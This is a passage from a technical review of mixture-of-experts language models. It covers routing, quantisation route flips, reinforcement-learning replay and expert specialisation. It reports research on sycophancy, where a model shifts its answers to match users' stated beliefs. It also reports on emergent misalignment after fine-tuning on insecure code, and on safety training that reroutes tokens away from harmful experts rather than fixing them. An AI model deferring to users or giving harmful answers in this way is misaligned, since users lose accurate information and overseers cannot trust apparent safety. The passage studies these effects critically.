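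Sycophancy is a model's tendency to change its answer to match what the user believes. Hassani, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *THESIS-MoE*, looked for its source in OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE and IBM's Granite. They used 8,234 multiple-choice questions in which the user states an opinion, and made a version of each without the opinion. They then compared the logits of the two answers:

preference = logit of the answer that agrees with the user − logit of the other answer

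belief push = preference with the opinion − preference without it

Suppose the two answers have logits of 1.0 and 2.0 without the user's opinion, and 2.5 and 2.0 with it. The preference rises from −1.0 to 0.5, so the belief push is 1.5. If the model agrees with the user but would have preferred that answer just as strongly without the opinion, the push is zero.

To find the components responsible, Hassani and colleagues ran a question with and without the opinion and swapped one component's output between the runs. If the component carries the effect, inserting its output from the run without the opinion should reduce the effect, and the reverse swap should produce it. All the components they selected were in the upper half of the layers. In OLMoE, these included six attention layers and three mixture-of-experts layers. In a finer search of the same model, they selected eight attention heads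 and five experts.

In Qwen1.5-MoE, by contrast, the search selected eight attention layers, one mixture-of-experts layer and no individual experts. Hassani and colleagues attribute the absence of individual experts from the selection to the model's shared experts, which process every token and so cannot show up in a comparison of routes. Sycophancy in this model therefore seems to depend mainly on components that serve all domains.

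#### Editing outputs and editing routes

Hassani and colleagues next tried to remove the push. For each component, they averaged the change in its output caused by the opinion, which gave a vector d. With d̂ as the same vector scaled to length 1, they edited the component's output o in two ways:

constant: o′ = o − c · d

conditional: o′ = o − c · (o · d̂) · d̂

The number c sets the strength of the edit. If c is 1 and d is (3, 0), both edits turn an output of (3, 2) into (0, 2). An output of (0, 2) has no component along d, so the conditional edit leaves it unchanged, but the constant edit changes it to (−3, 2).

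A third method trained a small gate at each component to set how much to subtract. For comparison, FARE, a routing method, moved router weight away from experts associated with the user's belief. Each cell of the table gives the share of the belief push removed, then the GSM8K score as a percentage of the unedited model's score.

| Method | OLMoE | Qwen1.5-MoE | Granite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing routes (FARE) | 39% / 68% | 23% / 83% | 41% / 85% |
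| Constant subtraction | 42% / 72% | 31% / 65% | 38% / 75% |
| Conditional subtraction | 77% / 100% | 87% / 92% | 60% / 103% |
| Learned gate | 90% / 115% | 63% / 111% | 32% / 115% |

Hassani and colleagues conclude that sycophancy depends more on what components compute than on which experts the router selects. Results from the conditional methods support this except on Granite, where the learned gate removed less of the push than FARE did. But constant subtraction also edits what components compute, and it did little better than FARE. Much of the conditional methods' advantage therefore seems to come from making the edit depend on the activation. A routing method that acted only when the user's opinion was affecting the model might also do better than FARE.

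The comparison has two other problems. The edits covered attention as well as experts, so the figures do not show how much of the trait is in the experts. The methods may also have acted on different amounts of text. Hassani and colleagues say that every edit acts only on the token where the model chooses its answer, which would leave perplexity on plain text unchanged. But FARE raised perplexity markedly in two of the models, so it apparently changed routes at other tokens too. This could explain part of the damage it did to the models' performance in mathematics.

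The study makes a good case that attention and experts both carry sycophancy. But because it selects one set of components per model rather than one per subject, it cannot show whether sycophancy in medical answers comes from different experts than sycophancy in answers about code.

### Experts for user preferences

Islam and colleagues studied a broader group of traits. They trained OLMoE, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Mixtral to follow preferences about style, background knowledge, informativeness and harmlessness that were stated before the user's question. As in the work on context faithfulness, they trained the routers first and then the most frequently selected experts in each layer.

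They compared the models before and after this training with a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that learns one set of features for two models. Each feature has a separate output vector for each model. If the vector for the trained model is much longer, the feature mostly represents something the training added. In the one layer examined in each model, between 111 and 157 of at least 65,536 features met this standard.

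Islam and colleagues linked a feature to an expert if the router selected that expert more often for tokens that activated the feature than for other tokens in the same texts. One feature in the Qwen model responds to words about the audience's knowledge, such as "background", "expert" and "advanced". The router sends 52% of the tokens that activate this feature to expert 101 in layer 25.

These links between features and experts were judged by two scores from 0 to 1. Distinctiveness, which is high when different features have different experts, was 0.94 in the Qwen model. This means little by itself, because assigning each feature one of the layer's 128 experts at random would score about 0.99. Stability, which is high when different samples of text lead to the same expert, was 0.81. Random choices would almost never agree across samples, so the links are not due to chance.

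It is less clear what the experts do with these tokens. In OLMoE and the Qwen model, more than 80% of the features were active mainly on the stated preference rather than the response. An expert that receives the word "advanced" may help the model recognise a request for an advanced answer without helping to write one. The link could even reflect token identity, since routers often send particular words to particular experts. This objection applies less to Mixtral, where 41% of the features were active mainly in the response.

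Islam and colleagues also boosted the router scores of the linked experts in the models that had not learned to follow preferences. For every kind of preference, this brought the models' predictions closer to those of the trained versions than boosting random experts did. They describe the linked experts as necessary for the behaviour, but showing that would require disabling them in the trained models and checking whether the models stopped following preferences.

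Because the two-stage training changed only certain experts, the training method may partly explain where the new features are located. The preferences also weren't specific to a subject. An expert that helps a model write for beginners could do so in both chemistry and law.

### Routes follow the topic more than the manner

If a different group of experts produced each manner of responding, routes should change when the manner changes. Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *RARE*, found that routes change much less with manner than with topic. In three models, responses to the same request in different manners had more similar routes than responses to different requests in the same manner.

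Researchers also compared coding and translation requests with versions designed to make the model respond differently. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between the routes was only 0.035 for one task and 0.010 for the other. Switching between coding and translation changed the routes far more. In another test, the divergence was 0.10 between requests with the same topic and structure but different intentions, compared with 0.23 to 0.24 for random pairs.

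These tests mostly compared answering with declining, which is a cruder difference in manner than tone or deference. Two responses to the same request also share its wording as context and probably repeat some of it, which makes their routes more similar regardless of what the router responds to. Style can affect routing when the topic varies less, as among the mathematics solutions that Wang and colleagues compared.

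The results count against the second premise if "stored in experts" means that the router chooses between a polite expert and a rude one. But one expert can produce different outputs from different hidden states, so a topic's experts could still help determine the manner. Each topic's experts might then hold their own version of a trait, as the argument requires. Similar routes are equally compatible with attention setting the manner for all topics and passing it to whichever experts the router selects.

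#### Forcing a route

Athmaram and colleagues reversed the test by forcing tokens onto a route and observing the text the model generated. They worked mainly with Qwen3-30B-A3B. To build a route for religion, they ran words such as "prayer" and "scripture" through the model and recorded which expert most often ranked first for them at each layer. During generation, they added a fixed amount to those experts' scores and let the router choose the other seven experts as usual.

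If routes controlled the topic, forcing the model to use a route for religion should have made it write about religion. A route built from Chinese words made English religious words about seven times as likely at the next token as a random route did, but only raised their probability from 0.12% to 0.83%. Forcing routes for concepts hardly changed the text that the model wrote.

Forcing a route changed the format of text much more. When Athmaram and colleagues forced the colon in a Python type annotation onto the route that colons take in clock times, digits rose from 9% to 79% of the output, compared with 2% for a random route. Routes that naturally follow the topic can therefore have little effect on it, even though forcing a route can change the text's format.

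The difference may arise because each digit the model writes makes another digit more likely. Forcing the route for only the first four tokens still gave 60% digits. Athmaram and colleagues suggest that religious words do not reinforce themselves in this way. A behavioural trait might resemble format in this respect, since agreeing with the user at the start of a response could make further agreement more likely, but they did not test any behavioural traits.

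Their method also gives experts unusually large influence. It raised the router weight of the religion experts to about 0.96, compared with about 0.42 for a top expert under normal routing. At roughly the normal weight, these experts still raised the probability of religious words to about 3.5 times its usual level. But removing one expert that the router had selected without intervention caused no reliable loss. So experts can steer the output even when the model does not depend on any one of them.

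### Safety training that changes the route

Training can change a mixture-of-experts model's behaviour by changing what the experts do or by sending tokens to different experts. Liang and colleagues argue that ordinary safety training relies heavily on rerouting tokens. If only some experts produce harmful responses, training can reduce the loss by routing tokens away from them. The model's responses then look safer, but the experts it avoids have changed less than one would infer from the results.

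They tested this in OLMoE by recording the original model's routes on three sets of adversarial prompts. They then trained the whole model to respond safely and made it use the original routes while it read the prompts. They repeated the test on a model trained with RASA, their own method, which first retrains selected experts with the routers frozen and then trains the routers with the experts frozen. The table shows the share of harmless responses.

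| Prompt set | Original model | Ordinary training | Ordinary training, original routes | RASA | RASA, original routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 47% | 99% | 61% | 100% | 94% |
| Second | 10% | 100% | 54% | 100% | 96% |
| Third | 24% | 100% | 55% | 100% | 96% |

When the trained model used the original routes, it lost much of the benefit of ordinary training, but between about a quarter and a half of the improvement remained across the three sets. On the second set, it still gave harmless responses 54% of the time, against 10% for the original model. Liang and colleagues accept that ordinary training repaired the experts to some extent.

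The test may exaggerate how little ordinary training repaired the experts. Ordinary training adjusts routers and experts together, so the experts learn to work with the new routes. Restoring the original routes creates combinations that never occurred in training, which could undo good behaviour even in experts that had changed a great deal. RASA's experts were trained with the routers frozen, so restoring the original routes should disrupt them less. Restoring those routes on harmless tasks would show whether the model trained in the ordinary way gets worse at those too.

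RASA also provides some evidence for the second premise. Copying only its retrained experts into the original model raised the share of harmless responses from 10% to 74%, so experts can store a large part of a trait when training puts it there. Ordinary training can also change attention, however, so this result doesn't show that it would store the trait in the experts.

Training of this kind could make behaviour depend on the domain. If a model behaves well because it avoids certain experts, the old behaviour might return on subjects whose tokens need those experts. Liang and colleagues varied the form of their prompts but not the subject, so they did not observe this effect, though their results make it plausible.

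### Whether narrow training spreads

Fine-tuning is the most direct test of the third premise. If training on one domain changed only that domain's experts, a trait learned there should stay there, but in fine-tuned models such traits often spread to other domains. Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o to write insecure code and found that it gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect they called emergent misalignment.

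In dense models, part of the explanation seems to be that narrow training changes how the model represents prompts in general. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned dense Qwen models on narrow data and compared hidden states before and after. Hidden states shifted in similar directions on the training prompts and on unrelated prompts. A dense model has no separate experts that could keep such a change inside one domain.

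In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) ran a similar experiment on 12 open models, some dense and some mixture-of-experts. They fine-tuned one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code. Both copies then completed 240 sentences on subjects such as deception, power and harm, and a language model scored the completions for alignment from 0 to 10. Comparing the two copies separates the effect of insecure code from that of fine-tuning on any code.

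The table shows the five models in which the copy trained on insecure code scored significantly lower in at least one of two runs.

| Model | Type | Total parameters | Loss of alignment, first run | Loss of alignment, second run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Mixture of experts | 671B | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | Mixture of experts | 671B | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 |
| Qwen3-235B | Mixture of experts | 235B | 1.02 | 1.21 |
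| Llama-3.1-70B | Dense | 70B | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | Mixture of experts | 30B | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 |

The only two models with a consistent effect are mixtures of experts, so routing does not prevent a trait from spreading. Code is also among the domains with the clearest expert preferences, which makes it a fairly demanding test, although Schreiber and Goldstein did not record routes. Shared experts can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen3 models have none. The trait could have spread through attention, which the fine-tuning also adjusted, or through routed experts that process both code and prose.

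These results do not show that mixture-of-experts models are more prone to the effect, because architecture is hard to separate from size. The effect grew with size (correlation 0.67), and the only models above 200 billion parameters were mixtures of experts. Among the smaller models, gpt-oss-20b moved slightly the other way, and the copy trained on insecure code scored 0.97 points higher.

Fine-tuning on reckless medical advice lowered alignment scores in all 12 models. This less clearly shows behaviour spreading beyond the training topic, because several test sentences also concern safety and harm. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions that is further from the training data, fell in seven of the 12. *Defending MoE LLMs against Harmful Fine-Tuning via Safety Routing Alignment (2025)* similarly reports that ordinary fine-tuning made mixture-of-experts models less safe while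 improving their performance on the task. It concerns training on harmful data, though, so the models may have learned the harmful behaviour directly.

No study appears to have fine-tuned a dense and a mixture-of-experts model of similar size and training on the same narrow data and compared the results. Schreiber and Goldstein cite Rim and colleagues (2025) for the finding that small mixture-of-experts models are less vulnerable than dense ones to fine-tuning that weakens safety, but believe that size matters more than architecture. Training a matched pair of small models on insecure code might reveal little, since the smallest models in their study hardly changed. Training on medical advice might be more informative, provided the test questions were not about medicine.

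Such a comparison would also need to separate experts from attention. Training only the routed experts in one copy of the model and only attention in another would show which of them lets a trait spread. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) gives some reason to suspect attention. It looks for attention heads associated with misaligned behaviour in models fine-tuned separately on narrow tasks, and identifies three locations that the models share. Activations at those locations can partly substitute for one another across models. If mixture-of-experts models also learn misaligned behaviour in their attention heads, that behaviour could reach every domain even if no two domains shared an expert.

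## Whether routing makes outputs less consistent

A model can be inconsistent in three ways. It may answer the same prompt differently on two occasions, answer a question differently when it is paraphrased or translated, or behave differently across subjects, for example by deferring to users about medicine but not about code. Tiny rounding errors can change which experts a router selects, which makes mixture-of-experts models less consistent when the same prompt is repeated. This effect is much smaller than the number of changed routes suggests, and there is little evidence on whether routing also makes answers vary with a question's wording.

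### Near-ties between experts

Suppose a router with k = 2 gives experts A, B and C scores of 2.0, 1.00 and 0.98. It selects A and B, with weights of about 0.73 and 0.27. The router margin, which is the gap between the last expert selected and the first one left out, is only 0.02. If a small error lowers B's score to 0.98 and raises C's to 1.00, the router selects A and C instead, again with weights of 0.73 and 0.27. The layer's output then changes by:

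0.27 × (output of C − output of B)

This expression does not include the size of the error. Without C, the same error would only have lowered B's weight from 0.269 to 0.265. In a dense layer, a small enough change in the input always makes only a small change in the output. The same is true of a top-k layer except at a near-tie, where an arbitrarily small change can replace one expert with another. Gu (2026), in *Detecting a Route Flip Is Easier Than Knowing Whether to Fix It*, points out that every top-k router has boundaries where this can happen, unless it always selects the same experts.

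A route flip, meaning a change in the selected experts, may have little effect on the output. The experts that swap places are near the selection cutoff, so they have low weights compared with the other selected experts. They may also give similar outputs. *Router Drift Control* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the extreme case, in which two experts with equal weights and identical outputs swap places and every token probability stays the same. Later layers may also compensate for a difference, and the model's next token changes only if two candidate tokens were nearly tied. Engmann and colleagues found that removing seven of a token's eight experts at one early layer of OLMoE increased loss only slightly, so swapping one low-weighted expert should usually be harmless.

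### Compressed models

Quantisation saves memory by storing a model's numbers with fewer bits. Four bits allow 16 distinct values and eight allow 256, so 4-bit storage causes much larger rounding errors. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) measured the effect on routing in OLMoE and Qwen3-30B-A3B. Felicio ran the original and quantised versions on the same text and counted the positions where their most likely next token differed. The routers kept their usual precision, so when they chose different experts, the cause was errors in the hidden states they received.

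Near-ties were common. Median router margins ranged from 0.047 to 0.078 nats (units of the natural logarithm), and 62% to 79% of router decisions had a margin below 0.1. At a margin of 0.05, the first expert left out would have received about 5% less weight than the last one selected. The tests covered school mathematics, exam questions and encyclopaedia text, and OLMoE was also tested on code. The medians differ by less than a factor of two, so there is little sign that one kind of text is far more exposed to route flips than another.

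4-bit compression changed the set of selected experts in 40% to 57% of cases, counting each token at each layer as one case. Felicio then gave every router in the compressed model the original model's scores, which restored both the experts and their weights. This removed only 7% to 15% of the changes in the most likely token. With 8-bit compression, it removed 48% to 66%.

Routing probably changes more tokens at 4 bits than at 8 bits, even though it accounts for a smaller share of the changes (10% rather than 60%). In the study's dense models, rounding to 4 bits moved the predicted probabilities about 120 times as far as rounding to 8 bits, measured by KL divergence. The number of changed tokens grows roughly as the square root of KL divergence, so about 11 times as many should change at 4 bits. If the mixture-of-experts models are similar, 10% of the changes at 4 bits is more tokens than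 60% of the changes at 8 bits. Routing's share is smaller at 4 bits because the errors that compression causes directly grow faster than those caused by routing.

Felicio warns that some of the flips at 8 bits may also come from exact ties. In the number format the routers used, possible scores between 4 and 8 are spaced about 0.03 apart, which is not far below the typical margin, so two experts can get equal scores.

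A changed token need not change the answer, so none of these figures measures how often answers are wrong. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, found that in one compressed version of Qwen3-30B-A3B, the top-ranked expert changed in 31% of cases and at least one selected expert in 87%. Yet scores on tests of general knowledge, mathematics and code fell by only 1.8 to 2.6 percentage points. A compressed version of Qwen3-14B, a dense model with no routes to change, lost 3.0 points on the code test and less than a point on general knowledge, and gained slightly in mathematics.

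### Harmful and helpful flips

Gu asked which route flips do the damage. The experiment simulated 4-bit storage of the model's attention cache, which holds information about earlier tokens, and left the rest of OLMoE unchanged. It then measured how much of the increase in loss disappeared when the model had to use its original routes:

routing's share = (loss with free routes − loss with original routes) / (loss with free routes − loss of the unmodified model)

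In one run, the damaged cache raised the loss by 0.0757. Restoring the original routes removed 0.0175 of that increase, so routing accounted for 23% of it. This share averaged 31% over five repeats and was 43% on text kept back for a final check. When Gu compressed the experts' weights instead of the cache, routing accounted for at least about 12% of the damage, in line with Felicio's 7% to 15%.

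A small router margin was a fairly good sign that a flip had occurred, scoring 0.772 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It did not predict whether the flip was harmful (0.490), and neither did more complex predictors that used router scores from all 16 layers.

About 57% of the flips in OLMoE made the correct next token less likely, and most of the rest made it more likely. In DeepSeekMoE-16B, harmful flips raised the loss by 0.204 and helpful ones lowered it by 0.182, so the two nearly cancelled. This would be expected if flips happen at near-ties, because the router scores the two experts almost equally and there is no strong reason for the replacement to be worse.

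Repairing only the harmful flips is therefore difficult. Gu identified the tokens in OLMoE that benefited when every original route was restored at once. Restoring the routes of only those tokens recovered just 8.9% of the routing damage, compared with 8.4% for the same number of tokens chosen at random. A token's effect can change when its neighbours keep their new routes.

The practical effects in this experiment were small. The damaged cache caused no clear drop in accuracy on 500 questions from an easy science exam. A real 4-bit cache raised the loss only about a ninth as much as the simulated one, and the estimate of routing's share of that increase was too uncertain to rule out zero.

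### Other requests in the same batch

Companies that run language models process many users' requests together in a batch, so other people's requests can alter an answer. This can happen in two ways, one of which occurs only in mixture-of-experts models.

A capacity limit caps how many tokens an expert can process per batch. If the limit is 100, the 101st token routed to an expert must skip it or go to another expert, even though the token's hidden state and scores are the same as they would be if it were alone in the batch. Falke and colleagues tested such a cap in training. If a provider also used one when answering users, the text of one request could directly change the route of another. A system without a cap avoids this problem.

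Rounding affects dense models too. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. With three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. Graphics chips often add numbers in a different order when the batch size changes. According to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), the company Thinking Machines Lab identified this as a primary reason most language model services give users varying answers. Answers can vary even when the model always picks its most likely token, because rounding can change which token that is, and one changed token affects everything that follows. In a mixture-of-experts model, the same rounding differences can also change which experts process a token.

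Verma tested whether this makes mixture-of-experts models more sensitive to the batch. Each model answered the same prompt in five situations: alone, in batches of 8, 32 and 128 copies of the prompt, and among 128 mixed requests. The models always picked their most likely token. The table shows how many different answers each model gave over repeated tests.

| Model | Type | Different answers per test |
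|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Dense | 1 |
| Qwen3-14B | Dense | 2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Mixture of experts | 2 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Mixture of experts | 3.8 (average) |

This is weak evidence of a difference. Qwen3-30B-A3B gave more answers than the smaller dense model but no more than the larger one, so most of the evidence comes from gpt-oss-20b, which is from another developer and differs in many other ways. An earlier single test found four answers for Qwen3-30B-A3B and two for Qwen3-8B, but those counts did not recur. Verma also did not record the routes, so even the extra variation in gpt-oss-20b may have nothing to do with its router.

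Dense models have no routing, but their outputs can also vary a great deal. When Verma switched between two implementations of the same attention calculation, the answer text changed on 39% to 55% of mathematics problems in three dense models. Verma also reran one of the models with the same implementation, and the text changed on less than 1% of problems. Most of the changes between implementations did not affect correctness. When the output limit was high enough for Qwen3-8B to finish its answers, its text differed on 55% of the problems, but its accuracy was 90.2% with one implementation and 92.6% with the other.

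Developers can remove the effect of batch size on rounding by always adding numbers in the same order. This also prevents the route flips that such rounding causes, though it would not prevent inconsistency caused by a limit on tokens per expert. Using a fixed order makes models slower. *IsoMoE* (2026) cites a drop of up to 52% in the tokens that Llama-3 models process per second. *LLM-42* (2026) reports a drop of 56% when a single request in a batch needs a repeatable answer, because the whole batch then has to use the slower method.

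### Different routes in generation and training

Reinforcement learning offers a cleaner test of how much routing adds to these differences. The model writes answers, the system scores them, and training makes the tokens in high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually generate the answers with one program and train the model with another, and the two programs round numbers differently even when they hold identical weights.

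In *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had Qwen3-30B-A3B answer 2,048 mathematics problems in a generation program, then ran the same text through a training program. About 10% of router decisions differed. Each token passes through 48 routers, so 94% of tokens had a different expert in at least one layer.

The KL divergence between the two programs' token probabilities was 0.0015 for this model and 0.0006 for the dense Qwen3-8B. When Ma and colleagues made the training program use the experts recorded during generation, the mixture-of-experts model's divergence fell to about 0.0008, which closed almost nine-tenths of the gap with the dense model. This is good evidence that route flips themselves make a model less repeatable, because only the routes changed.

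The mismatch matters because training relies on the probabilities it calculates being the ones that produced the answer. Tokens whose probabilities differed by more than a factor of two between training and generation were about ten times as common in the mixture-of-experts model as in the dense one. Training may also adjust experts that weren't used to generate the answer. In one experiment with a standard algorithm, training collapsed at step 120.

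Rollout Routing Replay, the method Ma and colleagues propose, keeps the recorded choice of experts but recalculates their weights by applying the usual softmax to the training program's scores for those experts.

Suppose the generation program selected experts A and B with scores of 2.0 and 1.00, but the training program scores A, B and C at 2.0, 0.98 and 1.00. The training program would train A and C without replay, but replay makes it train A and B, with weights of about 0.735 and 0.265 recalculated from its own scores. Recalculating the weights lets the router keep learning how to weight the recorded experts. Replay slowed training by about 3%.

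#### When the router has changed

Replay is better suited to mismatches caused by rounding errors than to those caused by model updates. Developers often update the model several times before they have used all the answers it generated, so the current router may now select other experts. Forcing the old route may then keep training from reaching those experts, as *PR2* (2026) warns. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) notes that the two causes are hard to separate in a mixture-of-experts model.

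Jin and colleagues make the same objection and propose discarding the answers whose routes have changed most. For each layer, they compare the share of selections that each expert received in the two programs:

drift = ½ Σ |share in generation − share in training|

If one expert's share falls from 30% to 20% and another's rises from 10% to 20%, the drift is 0.10. The measure does not count flips that offset each other, such as expert B replacing expert C for one token and C replacing B for the next. The drift is averaged over layers, and about 8% of answers are dropped.

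The method includes a separate correction that weights tokens according to their probabilities, so the fairest comparison is with that correction alone. When Qwen3-30B-A3B trained on answers from older versions of itself, dropping high-drift answers raised its best average score on two competition mathematics exams by 5.5 points. When it trained on fresh answers with a single update per batch, the gain was 7.8 points on logic puzzles, but changes on three mathematics tests ranged from a loss of 1.5 points to a gain of 1.1.

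Others have also had mixed results with replay. *Towards Stable and Effective Reinforcement Learning for Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) tested two versions, judged both insufficient, and instead gave less weight to tokens whose routes had shifted. *Miles v0.1* (2026), a report on a training system that supports replay, expects it to have limited effect when generation and training run independently, because the two then differ for many other reasons. The papers disagree partly about which problem replay should solve. It works well when the generation and training programs differ only in rounding, and less well when the router has changed.

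Replay also cannot make a finished model more repeatable for its users, because there is no recorded route for a new prompt.

### Paraphrases and translations

A model that always gives the same answer when a prompt is repeated may still give different answers to "Is this contract valid?" and "Does this contract bind the parties?" Researchers cannot test whether routing contributes to this difference by replaying one prompt's routes on the other, because replay requires the same tokens in the same positions.

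Paraphrases may have similar routes, since similar hidden states get similar router scores. *Probing Semantic Routing in Large Mixture-of-Expert Models* (2025) supports this indirectly. It compared pairs of sentences that share a word, and found that Mixtral and DeepSeek-R1 sent the word to more of the same experts when it had the same sense in both sentences. But these tests kept the word the same and varied its meaning, so they didn't test whether different wordings of the same meaning get similar routes.

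Wang and colleagues came closer in a test of the Ling-mini model. They asked it to explain the same concept in plain and in mathematical language, and to solve competition problems in different languages. They also asked it to explain different concepts in the same style. While reading the prompts, the model used its experts in almost the same proportions for both prompts in each pair. This was true even when the concepts differed, so the similarity cannot be a sign of shared meaning. It may come from instructions and formatting that the prompts shared.

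Once the model began to answer, the similarity stayed high for some pairs and fell sharply for others. Some of that fall is unavoidable because Chinese and English answers contain different tokens, so their routes can diverge even when their meaning is the same. Bandarkar and colleagues asked factual questions in many languages. Their results suggest that routing may contribute to disagreement between answers in different languages, but they cannot separate the effect of the route from that of the hidden state.

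The 60% expert overlap reported by Wang and colleagues is not evidence on whether routing makes outputs less consistent. They ran pairs of written solutions to the same question through one mixture-of-experts model and listed the experts that handled 80% of the selections for each solution. The two lists overlapped by 60% on average, over three such models. The abstract describes this as the expert overlap between different models answering the same question, but those 60 models only wrote the solutions. Comparing experts across models would make no sense, because expert 5 in one model has no relation to expert 5 in another.

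The routes for two attempts at the same problem by the same writer overlapped by much more than 60%. But this comparison covers only routes, and two solutions with different routes may well reach the same answer. To connect routing with disagreement, researchers would need to check whether pairs of paraphrases with less similar routes get conflicting answers more often, even after controlling for differences in the hidden states before routing.

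### Reading a prompt and writing an answer

Any test of whether routing makes outputs less consistent would have to track which experts the model uses while writing its answer, not just while reading the prompt. Wang and colleagues compared how gpt-oss-20b routed a question from a very difficult exam and an encyclopaedia passage on the history of Wimbledon. In the later layers, the model used nearly the same experts to read both. The routing patterns diverged only as the model wrote its answer to the exam question.

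They also kept only 12 of the 32 experts in each of the last two layers, choosing the ones that a single handwritten paragraph used most. This raised the loss on prompts about four topics by less than 10%. The loss rose substantially when the text included the model's answers, so the removed experts mattered more for generating answers than for processing prompts.

According to Wang and colleagues, the likely cause is that gpt-oss-20b begins every answer with the same few formatting tokens. Its last layers prepare for those tokens whatever the prompt is about, so their hidden states become alike across prompts. Removing the formatting around the prompt weakened the effect, and ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B, which does not write out its reasoning, showed no comparable effect. In a model like gpt-oss-20b, two paraphrases of a prompt could have identical late-layer routes while the model reads them and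 still lead to different answers.

### Random flips and lasting traits

Route flips from rounding are also a poor explanation for why a model's character differs between subjects, because they behave like noise. They vary with the batch and the hardware, and in Gu's experiments they helped the model's predictions nearly as much as they hurt them.

A flip could still determine how a single conversation goes. If "yes" and "no" are almost equally likely as the first word of a reply to a user's claim, a change of expert might lead the model to agree, and the rest of the reply would probably follow. Another time, it might lead the model to disagree. Over many repeats, the model would agree about as often as it would have without the flips.

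A lasting difference in deference between medicine and code would need a lasting cause, such as different experts with different training. Experiments on flips do not test for such a cause. Asking each question many times would help separate inconsistency from a difference in character. The spread among answers to the same question measures repeatability, and a difference in average deference between subjects could reflect character.

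## Training models for cleaner specialisation

Ordinary training gives experts partly different roles but does not guarantee that a developer could delete one expert and lose only, say, medical knowledge. Balancing load over a global batch helps experts specialise but does not determine what they specialise in. Researchers have therefore tried training experts on separate data, rewarding different routes for different domains, making experts very small, and restricting how routes change between layers. Most of these methods reduce general performance only slightly. However, "specialised" means something different in each, and researchers have rarely tested whether removing an expert removes one ability and leaves the others intact.

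### Training experts on separate data

The most direct way to make an expert specialise in a domain is to train it only on that domain. *Branch-Train-MiX* (Sukhbaatar, Golovneva and colleagues, 2024) starts with one dense model and trains copies of it separately on domains such as code and mathematics. In each layer of the combined model, each copy's feed-forward network becomes one expert. The method averages the copies' other parameters, including attention, then trains the combined model to learn which experts should process each token.

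The last two steps undo some of the separation. Averaging mixes what the copies' attention layers learned, and the final training uses text from every domain, so an expert that began with code can pick up other things. Deleting the code expert would not delete everything the model learned from code. Zhang, Gritsch and colleagues (2024) argue in *BAM! Just Like That* that averaging also wastes much of what the specialised copies learned. A later variant, *BTS*, keeps the separately trained models frozen and connects them through small added layers.

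*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) is designed to let organisations contribute to a model without sharing their data, and withdraw later. It starts from a dense model of 7 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens of public web text. Each data owner builds a two-expert version of this model, with both experts copied from its feed-forward networks. The owner freezes attention and one expert, then trains the other expert and its row of the router on private data. Because every owner trains alongside the same frozen parts, the new experts stay compatible even though they never train together. Developers then place the experts side by side in one model and stack their router rows.

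Each owner's router was trained only to choose between that owner's expert and the public one, so the private experts' scores may not be comparable with each other. Shi and colleagues reduce this problem by adding a negative bias to each private expert's score. Suppose a token scores 1.0 for the public expert, 1.2 for a mathematics expert and 1.3 for a code expert. With a bias of −0.25, the private experts score 0.95 and 1.05, so only the code expert scores higher than the public one. Developers can also tune the joined router on public documents that resemble the private data.

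The table compares a FlexOlmo model with four experts (public text, mathematics, educational text and code) with other ways of using the same data. The average covers eight groups of tests.

| Model | Average | MMLU | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public model only | 36.9 | 57.0 | 8.1 | 1.0 |
| Branch-Train-MiX, final training on public data only | 40.0 | 56.2 | 16.8 | 6.4 |
| FlexOlmo | 47.8 | 59.9 | 50.7 | 17.3 |
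| Joint training, equal computation, half the data | 46.3 | 57.8 | 49.4 | 22.2 |
| Joint training, equal data, twice the computation | 51.5 | 63.1 | 53.4 | 27.0 |

Separate training therefore scores 3.7 points lower on average than joint training on the same data, and almost 10 points lower on code. With equal computation, FlexOlmo does slightly better than joint training. These tests used only 100 questions per subtask, so small differences may be noise. The comparison with Branch-Train-MiX is also unfair to that method, which normally trains on all the data after joining the experts. FlexOlmo also takes a lot of computation to run. The full version has eight experts and uses 20 billion parameters per token, compared with 7 billion for the public model.

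#### Deleting an expert along with its data

Deleting a data owner's expert and its router row removes almost everything the model learned from that owner's data, because training on the data changed no other parameters. The optional router tuning is a small exception, since the private data influences which public documents are used for tuning.

This is a strong guarantee about data, but a weaker one about abilities. The expert trained only on mathematics scored 18.1 on the code tests, not far below the code expert's 22.4, so deleting the code expert might still leave the model able to write a good deal of code.

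Shi and colleagues tested removal by deleting the news expert from the eight-expert model. The model became worse at writing news, while its results on other tasks barely changed. This is the intended pattern, but the full model had been only slightly better at news writing than the public model, whose training data excluded news articles (80.7 compared with 76.0). Mathematics would be a harder test, because the full model scored 48.5 and the public model 8.2.

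### Rewarding different routes for different domains

A jointly trained model can learn to separate domains if its loss rewards it for doing so. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Divergence Learning for MoE-based Language Models*, label each training sequence with a domain and add a term to the loss. At each layer, they compute it in three steps:

1. Average the router's probabilities over all the tokens in each sequence.
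2. Average these lists over all the sequences from one domain, which gives one list per domain.
3. Compute the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JS) between the lists for every pair of domains in the batch, and average its negative logarithm over the pairs:

divergence loss = average of −log(JS + ε)

The tiny constant ε keeps the logarithm finite when two lists are identical. Training lowers this loss by making the domains' lists less alike.

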